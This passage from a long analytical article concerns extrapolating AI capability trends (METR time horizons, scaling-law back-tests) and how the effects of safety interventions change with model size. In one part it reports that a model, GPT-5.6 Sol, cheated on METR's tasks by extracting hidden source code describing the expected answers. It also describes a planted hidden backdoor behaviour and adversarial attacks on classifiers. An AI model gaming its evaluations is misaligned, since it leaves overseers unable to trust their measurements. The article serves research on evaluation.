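There was also a dispute about horizons at 80% success. The post distinguishes the horizon for tasks of typical difficulty for their length from the horizon for tasks drawn at random. The two are equal at 50% success, but at 80% the horizon for random tasks is much shorter because the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post gives 80% horizons of 21.1 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones.

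The METR researcher objected that the lower figures looked too low. For the newest model in the analysis, the post gave about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model, also using random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post's analysis treated errors in estimated task lengths as real variation in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who completed them.

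This dispute affects forecasts less than the choice between a linear and a quadratic shape does. 21.1 minutes is 26 times 0.8 minutes, or 4.7 doublings, which is 20 months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. The post's linear shape delays the 80% dates by the same 20 months. Two analysts can therefore disagree about today's horizon by a factor of 26 and still forecast dates around 2032 that are less than two years apart.

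### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same horizons are compatible with a slowdown. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, was 6 June 2025, before they published in February 2026. The curve also fitted better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

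That comparison gives the S-curve an advantage, as they acknowledge. They fitted the S-curve directly to the horizons, whereas METR fitted its curve to their logarithms, and they measured both errors in horizon units. On that scale, the few newest models largely determine the error, and the horizons of models from before 2024 are all close to zero. The S-curve also has one more parameter than METR's curve, and they had no later data to test it on.

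They also proposed a model with a mechanism behind it:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base term represents the underlying language model, and the reasoning term represents training models to think before answering. Each follows its own S-curve. A product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because a new technology takes off as the previous one levels off. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the base term and June 2026 for the reasoning term. The forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough arrives.

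Later results are evidence against both curves. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the leading horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours, so the single curve should level off near four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the month the paper appeared, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval was 5.3 hours. METR measured it on an updated task suite, so the comparison isn't exact. The other curve plateaus after July 2026, but Newsroom America reported that METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

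Ge and colleagues offered their model as a plausible alternative to METR's trend, not as a rigorous forecast. But they are right more generally that a good exponential fit does not show that growth will stay exponential, and that a mechanism for the growth does not show it either unless we know whether the next breakthrough is coming.

### Where the trend starts

The choice of starting date can matter as much as the choice of curve. In a later note on the limits of the work, one of the original METR paper's main authors stands by its straight-line forecast of about 2030 for a one-month horizon, based on a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. The LessWrong post's linear fit gives 2028 because it uses only recent models. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, draws both trends and a third in which growth returns to the slower rate. Over two years, the horizon grows 11-fold with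 a doubling time of 7 months and 116-fold with one of 3.5 months.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The implied growth per year rose from a factor of 10 to a factor of 17, with no change in the AI models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

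The UK AI Security Institute's estimates for cyber tasks show that such a forecast can fail even when its direction is right. The institute first estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded both trends. These rates imply growth by factors of 2.8 and 5.9 over a year. A sign constraint would have been correct throughout but would not have prevented the underestimate.

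An extrapolation depends heavily on whether a recent jump is a single step or a change in slope, since a step happens once but a steeper slope keeps adding to the forecast. A current dispute about Anthropic depends on this distinction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its conclusion that progress since October 2025 has been roughly twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

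According to thezvi, one could still argue from public models alone that there was a one-time jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. Adding unreleased models makes that argument hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### When the yardstick runs out

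Measuring a single model's horizon also requires a curve that describes how success falls with task length. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. Models sometimes fail those tasks, and a few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. To test this effect, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

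METR then tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves with thicker tails, curves capped at 99.5% success, and monotone fits with no fixed shape. Across the reasonable ones, Opus 4.6's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon. These differences were smaller than the measurement's confidence interval, and generally smaller still for other models, whose horizons lie further within the suite's range. Little constrained the curve beyond the suite's 30-hour limit.

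By June 2026, this had become a serious problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. R&D World reports the resulting 50% horizons:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
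| Discard | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than a year and a half of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR said that none of the numbers was a robust measurement. Plotting any of them as an ordinary point on the trend would hide the choice of how to treat the attempts, which matters more than the choice between an exponential and a quadratic.

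In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In the full title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues say that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes longer tasks and also some that depend on judgement, where progress looks different. According to Newsroom America, AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

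Extending a trend from checkable tasks to other kinds of work is therefore also an extrapolation, even if the date stays the same. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extending METR's trend greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks an AI can complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

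If the typical task lengths are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through those two pairs of figures puts the 50% point at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That implies a doubling roughly every five months, close to METR's trend but from a much lower level. The calculation is rough because both 50% points are based on only two groups of tasks, and March's is well below the typical length of either group. It suggests that a forecaster could carry over the slope of METR's trend more safely than its level, although Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success.

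### Back-testing

The natural way to test an extrapolation is to fit the trend to the smaller models and compare its prediction with the largest model's measured result. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) did this in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* for the loss of language models in more than 40 families. Their data cover 485 models, and they estimated over 1,000 scaling laws.

Their best forecasts were typically off by 4%, about the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. As a baseline, they assumed that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one, which gave an average error of 18%. A baseline like this is essential because loss changes slowly, so a forecast with a 5% error might be barely better than assuming no improvement.

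They found that forecasting from models closer in size to the target generally helped, but that the effect was "neither strong nor monotonic". In the Pythia family, forecasts for a model 34 times larger were still reliable, although the smallest models didn't help. One unusual training run could harm a forecast more than the gap in size did, and cross-validation among the smaller models didn't reveal which run it was. They suggest using at least five models. The gap in size mattered more in the OPT family when they took the effect of model size from other research. Predicting the 175-billion-parameter model from models with 30, 13 and 8.7 billion parameters gave errors of 15%, 25% and 37% respectively.

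Later tests of extrapolation have had mixed results. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to 136 combinations of model size and compute in particle physics, then trained five models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that laws from small language models held over a tenfold range. Beyond that, small sampling differences led to large differences between forecasts, even though each fit used 128 runs. Far from the data, the forecast depends on the loss floor, and estimates of the floor varied widely between samples.

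The team's forecast for 1 trillion parameters extrapolates to 32 times the size of its largest model, nearly the same distance as the successful Pythia forecast. But those studies predicted loss, which is smooth and easy to measure precisely, and they had many runs or checkpoints. The team has four noisy scores, so the studies' success at that distance is weak evidence that the team's forecast will succeed.

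How the evaluator splits the data also matters, as it does for conformal intervals. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), a study of search models, held out one model size at a time and got an average error of 3.28%. When the held-out size is a middle one, the fit still includes larger models. A stricter test in the same study used only the three smallest models, trained on small data sets, to predict the results of the two largest models, trained on large ones.

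### A procedure

For the invented capability scores, the safeguards fit together as follows.

1. Write down the candidate forms and the known bounds before fitting. The bound of 100% rules out the straight line in the score. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the curve should also level off near 25% at the bottom, and known faulty items lower the ceiling.

2. Fit each form to the smaller scales and predict the largest. From the first three scores, the log-odds line predicts 60.6% at 32 billion parameters, the curve with a ceiling 58.2% and the power law 57.5%. The measured score is 60%, with a standard error of 3 points, so no form fails. Zhao and Ren also recommend looking for a pattern in the residuals, which can reveal a changing slope or floor.

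3. Average over the forms that remain, with weights chosen in advance or based on back-tests over a comparable distance. Equal weights give 78% at 1 trillion parameters.

4. Add a term for errors that all the forms share, such as a break beyond the data.

5. Forecast no further than the back-tests reached, unless there is separate evidence that the trend continues.

The average in the third step needs a standard error that includes the disagreement between forms. With w for the weight of a form, f for its forecast, s for its standard error and f̄ for the weighted average,

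variance = sum of w · (s² + (f − f̄)²)

Each form's standard error at 1 trillion is between 1 and 4 points. The combined standard error is about 6 points, and three quarters of the combined variance comes from disagreement between the forms. If the team had reported only the log-odds line, it would have published 84% with a standard error under 4 points.

For the fourth step, suppose back-tests on similar model families, each reaching 0.5 units of scale beyond the data, missed by 4 points more than measurement noise explains. If the slope is wrong, this error grows in proportion to distance and reaches 12 points at 1.5 units. If the trend instead drifts at random, the error grows with the square root of distance and reaches about 7 points. The total standard error is about 13 points in the first case and 9 in the second. Part of the back-test error comes from choosing the wrong form, so adding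 both terms counts some error twice, but with so little evidence, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

Averaging needs more care when the forecast is a date. The LessWrong post gives an example with equal weights on the quadratic and power-law shapes, which amounts to averaging their mean dates. Averaging dates fails once the saturating shape is included, because that shape almost never reaches the 125-year threshold and so has no mean date. The forecaster should instead average each shape's probability of reaching the threshold by a given year. With equal weights on all four shapes, that average can hardly exceed 75% for any year. The weights come mostly from judgement, since the data barely distinguish the shapes.

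### When to decline a forecast

An evaluator should not give a single number if reasonable functional forms lead to different decisions, if the posterior for the quantity that matters is nearly the same as the prior, or if the test cannot measure the value being forecast. The finite-time singularity is an example of the second problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of the third. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published all three figures and endorsed none.

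A team that declines to give a number can sometimes still settle the decision. If it needs to know whether the trillion-parameter model will score above 65%, it can report that all the bounded forms predict it will, provided the trend does not break. If the threshold is 80%, the log-odds line is above it and the other two are below, so the team should give the three forecasts separately and say what measurement would distinguish between them. One more test at 100 billion parameters probably wouldn't, because the forms predict between 66% and 70% there, and a single score with a standard error of 3 points could fit any of them.

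## Estimating how a safety intervention's effect changes with scale

A capability score needs one measured rate per model size, but an intervention effect needs two, each with its own error. The change to detect is also smaller relative to the error. In the last section's capability test, scores rose by 30 points over the tested range, ten times the standard error of one score. The team's four effects differ by at most 0.3, which is one standard error. More testing of the same models can remove at most about half of each effect's variance, because the rest comes from variation between training runs, and reducing that requires more training runs.

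An intervention's effect is hard to estimate precisely when the unwanted behaviour is rare. Suppose an intervention lowers the behaviour's rate from 20% to 11% in a small model and from 2% to 1% in a large one. Both are reductions of 0.70 in log-odds. With 500 independent conversations per condition, the standard error of the estimated reduction is 0.18 for the small model but 0.55 for the large one, because the large model shows the behaviour only about 15 times across both conditions.

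Rates near 100% cause the same problem. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested how often attacks make text classifiers give wrong answers. Its post *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reports that small models varied less between checkpoints, but suggests this was only because attacks on them nearly always succeeded. Among the larger models, changing the checkpoint or random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. In the follow-up paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues set the attack strength separately for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%.

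### The units can reverse the trend

The opening section gave an example of an effect that is constant in log-odds but shrinks in percentage points. The same effect can grow when measured as a ratio, as these invented rates show.

| | Smaller model | Larger model | Apparent trend in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated rate | 40% | 10% | |
| Treated rate | 20% | 4% | |
| Reduction in percentage points | 20 | 6 | Weakens |
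| Reduction in log-odds | 0.98 | 0.98 | Constant |
| Treated rate divided by untreated rate | 0.50 | 0.40 | Strengthens |

A significance test can't show which trend is right. If each rate came from 500 independent conversations, the fall in the effect measured in percentage points would be more than four standard errors, while the change in the log of the ratio would be less than one. Both results are correct because the difference and the ratio are separate measures of the effect.

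The ratio also depends on which outcome the team counts. The share of acceptable conversations rises from 60% to 80% in the smaller model, a factor of 1.33, and from 90% to 96% in the larger one, a factor of 1.07. By this ratio, the method appears weaker in the larger model. Log-odds don't have this problem, because swapping the two outcomes changes only the sign of the effect.

The method helps at both sizes by every one of these measures, but whether its effect grows or shrinks with scale depends on the units. A constraint on the sign of the trend therefore applies to only one choice of units. In percentage points, a constraint that the effect never weakens can't hold here, because the method would have to remove at least 20 points in the larger model, which shows the behaviour only 10% of the time without it.

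A developer deciding whether the method is worth using needs to know how many incidents it prevents, which depends on the percentage-point drop in the incident rate. Extrapolation works better in units in which similar interventions have had fairly constant effects across model sizes, with the forecast converted to percentage points afterwards. That conversion also requires a forecast of the rate without the method, so the team should publish the rates with and without it at every model size.

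### Relative scaling laws

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, model the ratio directly. They assume that the error E in each of two conditions follows a power law in training compute F, so that E = α·F^(−β). Dividing one law by the other gives

E_treatment / E_baseline = γ · F^Δβ, where Δβ = β_baseline − β_treatment

Here γ sets the initial gap between the conditions and Δβ determines how the gap changes. If Δβ is negative, the error falls faster in the treatment condition. The algebra is the same as in Zhao and Ren's comparison of two networks.

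Most of their "treatments" are kinds of test question rather than interventions. They trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 operations each, on three data sets. On one data set, loss fell over that range from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions and from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics questions. The ratio of humanities loss to science and mathematics loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which makes Δβ about −0.05.

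Held and colleagues describe this as convergence, but a power law can't level off at a ratio of 1. If the fitted trend continued, the humanities would become the easier subject at about twice the largest compute tested. Some other gaps widened, with errors on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English falling more slowly with compute than errors on American English. Held and colleagues interpret the sign of Δβ only when a bootstrap test is significant at the 5% level, to avoid reading too much into noise.

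For an intervention, the untreated models are the baseline. If size replaces compute in the law and the two models in the invented table differ tenfold in size, the fall in the ratio from 0.50 to 0.40 gives a Δβ of about −0.10. The law predicts a ratio of 0.32 after another tenfold increase in size. A single regression on the ratio estimates both the effect and its trend, and errors common to the two conditions partly cancel, as in the earlier paired comparisons.

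The assumption that both errors follow power laws is less safe for behaviour rates than for loss. A rate can't exceed 100%, and when the behaviour is rare, a judge's false alarms push the measured ratio towards 1, just as they shrank the log-odds effect earlier. Held and colleagues prefer ratios partly because a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in a big model's capabilities. That reason doesn't apply to harmful incidents, where the absolute difference in rates determines how many are prevented.

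### Adversarial training at different sizes

Adversarial training is a safety intervention in which developers repeatedly attack a model and train it on the examples that fooled it. Howe and colleagues applied it to classifiers built from two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion).

Before this training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, they succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

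Attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of training. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more compute overall, because each round uses more compute in a larger model. Large and small models seemed to benefit proportionally. Where large models started out more robust, they stayed more robust, but the gap didn't widen. Trained models could therefore be more robust at larger sizes without the intervention's effect growing with size.

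Howe and colleagues also compared the compute that attackers and defenders need. At every model size tested, if the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling theirs. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually reverse. This is an extrapolation, since the attacker was ahead at every size they tested.

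### Fixing the target and measuring the effort

Instead of applying the same treatment to every model and comparing effects, an evaluator can fix a target rate and measure how much treatment each model needs to reach it. Canale, whose review of published safety trends found no common direction, calls this amount the *alignment burden* B and models it as

B = a · N^α

where N is the model size. The exponent α is the slope of log B against log N. Checkpoints saved during one training run show when the model reaches the target, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate run for every amount of treatment.

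Canale applied this to the Pythia data from Howe and colleagues and registered the analysis before looking at the outcomes. The main analysis covers spam classifiers at eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs each. The burden is the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until attack success falls to 10% or less and remains at or below 10% at the next evaluated checkpoint. Accuracy on ordinary messages also has to stay within 2 points of its starting value.

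Because Howe and colleagues evaluated only some of the checkpoints, each burden is known only to lie between two values. A run might miss the target at one checkpoint and meet it at the next, having crossed it somewhere in between. The estimator therefore maximizes the probability of these ranges under

ln B = a + α ln N + error

with normal errors. Its intervals use a cutoff from Student's t distribution, which in simulations of this design gave coverage of 93 to 96%. The usual cutoff gave 90 to 92%.

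All 16 runs reached the target, and the estimate of α is 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The largest model was about 340 times the size of the smallest and thus used about 30 times as much compute. As a share of pretraining compute, this was a drop from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with size. The smallest model got up to 60 rounds and the largest got 5, and the attacks strengthened more slowly for the small models. This probably overstated how much training the small models needed and made α too low. The four smallest sizes shared a recipe, but the estimate of α from those sizes alone is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. On three other classification tasks, the estimates were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49.

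The exponent also depends on the method. When Canale analysed runs trained against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

### Why the threshold is 1

Knowing that α is positive tells a developer only that larger models cost more to correct in absolute terms. A developer of larger models also has more to spend. If the budget grows in proportion to N, the share of it that correction takes is

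B / N = a · N^(α − 1)

With α = 0.6, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the burden by 4 and cuts the share by 60%. With α = 1.2, the same increase multiplies the burden by 16 and raises the share by 58%. Constraining α to be positive would allow both cases, so it wouldn't determine whether the share falls as size increases. It would also barely change the estimate, because the Pythia interval already lies well above zero.

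The threshold depends on how the compute budget grows with model size. Every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grew in proportion to size. If a developer also increases the training data in proportion to size, compute grows as N² and the threshold becomes 2.

Training on one example takes compute roughly in proportion to N, so α is above 1 only if larger models need more examples. For Pythia, the number of examples fell as N^−0.42, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.31 for the exponent. Constraining the sign of this exponent in advance would assume the answer to whether α is above 1.

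Canale's decision rule leaves a margin around the threshold. It classifies a behaviour as relatively less burdensome to correct at scale if the whole interval for α is below 0.9, and as relatively more burdensome if the whole interval is above 1.1. If the whole interval lies between those values, the rule classifies the burden as keeping pace with the budget. Any other interval is inconclusive.

### A pilot from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

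In a second preregistered study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models at seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe for each. The method was low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. Each size had three runs, except the 72-billion-parameter model, which had one. The burden is the number of training examples the model needs to meet the target at two consecutive checkpoints, provided its score on a general knowledge test stays within 2 points of its starting score. Canale then converts this number to compute.

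The table shows *simultaneous* intervals, which are wide enough to have a joint coverage of about 95% over all five analyses in the study.

| Behaviour | Target | Exponent α | Simultaneous interval | Relative to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | At most 10% false answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Cheaper |
| Stated dispositions | At most 5% risky answers | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Cheaper |
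| Sycophancy | At most 55% agreement with the user | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

Here, "dispositions" means a model's answers about topics like seeking power or accepting correction. The ordinary 95% intervals are −0.39 to 0.22 for truthfulness and 0.36 to 0.60 for dispositions.

The remaining two analyses used a hidden behaviour that Canale had planted in models of up to 14 billion parameters. In one, the training targeted the behaviour's trigger, and α was 1.01, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 2.17. In the other, the training did not target the trigger, and the behaviour survived at four of the five model sizes, so the burden's exponent could not be measured.

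The sycophancy results show how much one training run can change an estimate. The only registered run at 72 billion parameters had trouble reaching its target, and the slope between the two largest sizes was 4.1. The exponent fitted to models with 7 billion parameters or more was 1.22. Canale then added two runs at 72 billion, and both reached the target about as quickly as models of the next smaller size. The exponent from 7 billion up fell to 0.93, and the overall estimate fell to 0.83 but was still undetermined.

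Fixing a target avoids comparing effects in different units, but the result still depends on the target. The untrained models' rate of false answers fell from 53% to 12% as size increased, so the largest model started almost at the 10% target. In an exploratory check, Canale set each model's target at half its own starting rate. The truthfulness exponent was then 0.57 (interval 0.10 to 1.00), compared with 0.09 when measured the same way with the original target. Much of the large models' apparent advantage therefore came from their lower starting rates. The dispositions exponent hardly changed, since the untrained rate of risky answers had no clear trend with size.

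Canale repeated both analyses on five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions. The dispositions exponent depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general ability during training and never met the target. Excluding that model raised the exponent to 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

An evaluator can calculate in advance whether such a study could give a clear answer. If σ is the scatter of ln B around the line, five sizes spaced evenly on a log scale over a hundredfold range give a 95% interval of about ±0.87σ for the line's slope. To narrow this to ±0.1, the evaluator must measure each burden to within about 11%. The Pythia runs had a scatter of 0.59, or a factor of 1.8.

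### Why small models can understate the exponent

A behaviour may have several causes that respond differently to scale. Suppose the total burden is a sum of power laws:

F(N) = a₁N^α₁ + a₂N^α₂ + …, with every a > 0

The local exponent, the slope at size N on logarithmic axes, is the average of the α's weighted by each term's share of the total. As N grows, the terms with larger exponents make up more of the total, which raises the local exponent. Canale proves that its rate of change with ln N equals the weighted variance of the α's. A variance is never negative, so the curve can only bend upwards. A straight line fitted to small models then understates both the exponent and the burden at every larger size.

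For an invented example, take F = 90·N^0.5 + 10·N^1.2, with the smallest model at N = 1.

| Size | Burden | Local exponent | Burden divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.57 | 100 |
| 10 | 443 | 0.75 | 44 |
| 100 | 3,412 | 1.02 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 42,657 | 1.15 | 43 |

A fit to the two smallest sizes gives an exponent of 0.65 and predicts a burden of 8,700 at size 1,000, about a fifth of the true value. It also leads to the wrong decision, because the burden's share of the budget falls at first but starts to rise at around size 100.

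The proof assumes that the burden is a sum of parts, each following a power law with a fixed exponent and a coefficient that isn't negative. If a part levels off or disappears in larger models, a fit to small ones can overestimate the exponent instead. The result also doesn't cover an effect measured in percentage points, which is one rate minus another and so has a negative term. Nor does it imply that every noisy fit will underestimate the exponent.

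The pilot gives some reason to doubt that the parts' effects are additive, because training for truthfulness also lowered the rate of risky answers by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14.

Still, the slopes in the pilot rose with model size. When Canale fitted only models from 3 billion parameters up, the exponent was 0.18 for truthfulness and 0.71 for dispositions. Curved fits put the local exponents at 72 billion parameters at 1.15 for truthfulness (interval 0.04 to 2.34) and 0.99 for dispositions (interval 0.63 to 1.33). Over the whole tested range, the correction needed grew more slowly than model size, but at the upper end it may already have been growing as fast. If failures that the evaluation misses grow at least as fast as those it detects, a fit to detected failures also understates the exponent for all failures.

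### Safety gains that come from competence

A safety score can improve with scale because models become better at the task, with little change in how well they avoid harm. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on planning tasks for robots, such as putting down a knife with a child nearby. They measured feasibility F (the plan achieves the goal), safety S (the plan achieves the goal without danger), and safety intention SI (the plan avoids danger, whether or not it would work). Software checked every plan against formal rules, so no language model had to judge it.

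Across 18 open models from 3 to 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised feasibility by 26.8 points, safety by 12.0 and safety intention by only 4.5. The three rates were related by

S ≈ F × SI

which explained 99% of the variation in safety among all 23 models. From a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to one with 405 billion, feasibility rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and safety intention from 41.4% to 52.0%. The product rises from 0.2% to 27%. With no change in safety intention it would still have reached 22%, so better planning alone accounts for about four fifths of the gain. By the same arithmetic, plans that work but are dangerous rose from 0.3% to about 25% of all tasks. An evaluator who reported only S would see safety improving while dangerous plans also became far more common.

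Three proprietary reasoning models had much higher safety intention, between 71% and 81%, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the models' training was responsible. Other reasoning models and other proprietary models stayed below 57%, so neither being a reasoning model nor being proprietary seems to be enough by itself.

Zhang and colleagues compared models rather than testing an intervention, but the same confusion can arise in intervention tests. A method that makes models better planners would raise S without making them more careful. Evaluators could detect this by measuring competence separately at every size, with and without the method. Howe and colleagues avoided a similar problem by attacking only examples that the classifier got right before the attack. Otherwise, weaker classifiers' ordinary mistakes would have counted as a lack of robustness.

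### Forecasting over the number of queries

Even if the trend with model size is clear, a test of a thousand prompts may miss behaviour that appears once in a million uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate over the number of queries instead. They estimate the probability p that each test query produces the behaviour, which can be above zero even if the behaviour hasn't appeared yet. They then predict the highest p among n queries of the same kind.

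Each query gets a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. The method assumes that the scores have the shape called Gumbel, for which the highest scores approximately follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a·ψ + b

where ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 0.1% and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 4.6% for 10,000 queries and 13% for 100,000.

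Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts of dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true risk in extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000. The paper reports 72% across all the settings tested. Its method had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. If the 72% and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside a factor of ten missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The paper's method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler one 72% of the time.

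Anthropic reports an average error of 0.05 when forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned choice on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller (0.14 compared with 0.18) on questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is where a forecast matters most.

Adding queries can't lower the highest probability among them, so the direction of change on this axis is certain, but errors of several orders of magnitude still occurred. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt. Their largest simulated deployments had about a thousand times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the billions a popular model handles.

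Forecasts over repeated attempts at the same task can run into the problem with sums of power laws. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the example of a chance of failing k times in a row that follows

A/k^α + B/k^β, with A much larger than B and α larger than β

The A term dominates when there are few attempts, so failure seems to vanish quickly. As attempts increase, the slower B term becomes dominant, and a line fitted to the early attempts predicts too much success. Estimates for different k also share samples and have unequal errors, which ordinary regression doesn't account for. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta-binomial model to the counts and make more attempts on the items with the fewest successes, because those items determine the results at large k.

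The number of queries can also change how useful an intervention looks. Suppose a method halves a behaviour's rate from 1 in 100,000 queries to 1 in 200,000. Over 1,000 queries, it lowers the chance of at least one incident from 1.0% to 0.5%. Over 100,000 queries, it lowers that chance from 63% to 39%, and over a million, from 99.995% to 99.3%, although it halves the rate in every case. Over two million queries, it lowers the expected number of incidents from twenty to ten. That may be valuable to a developer who can tolerate ten incidents but not twenty, but a developer who can't tolerate any needs a far stronger method.
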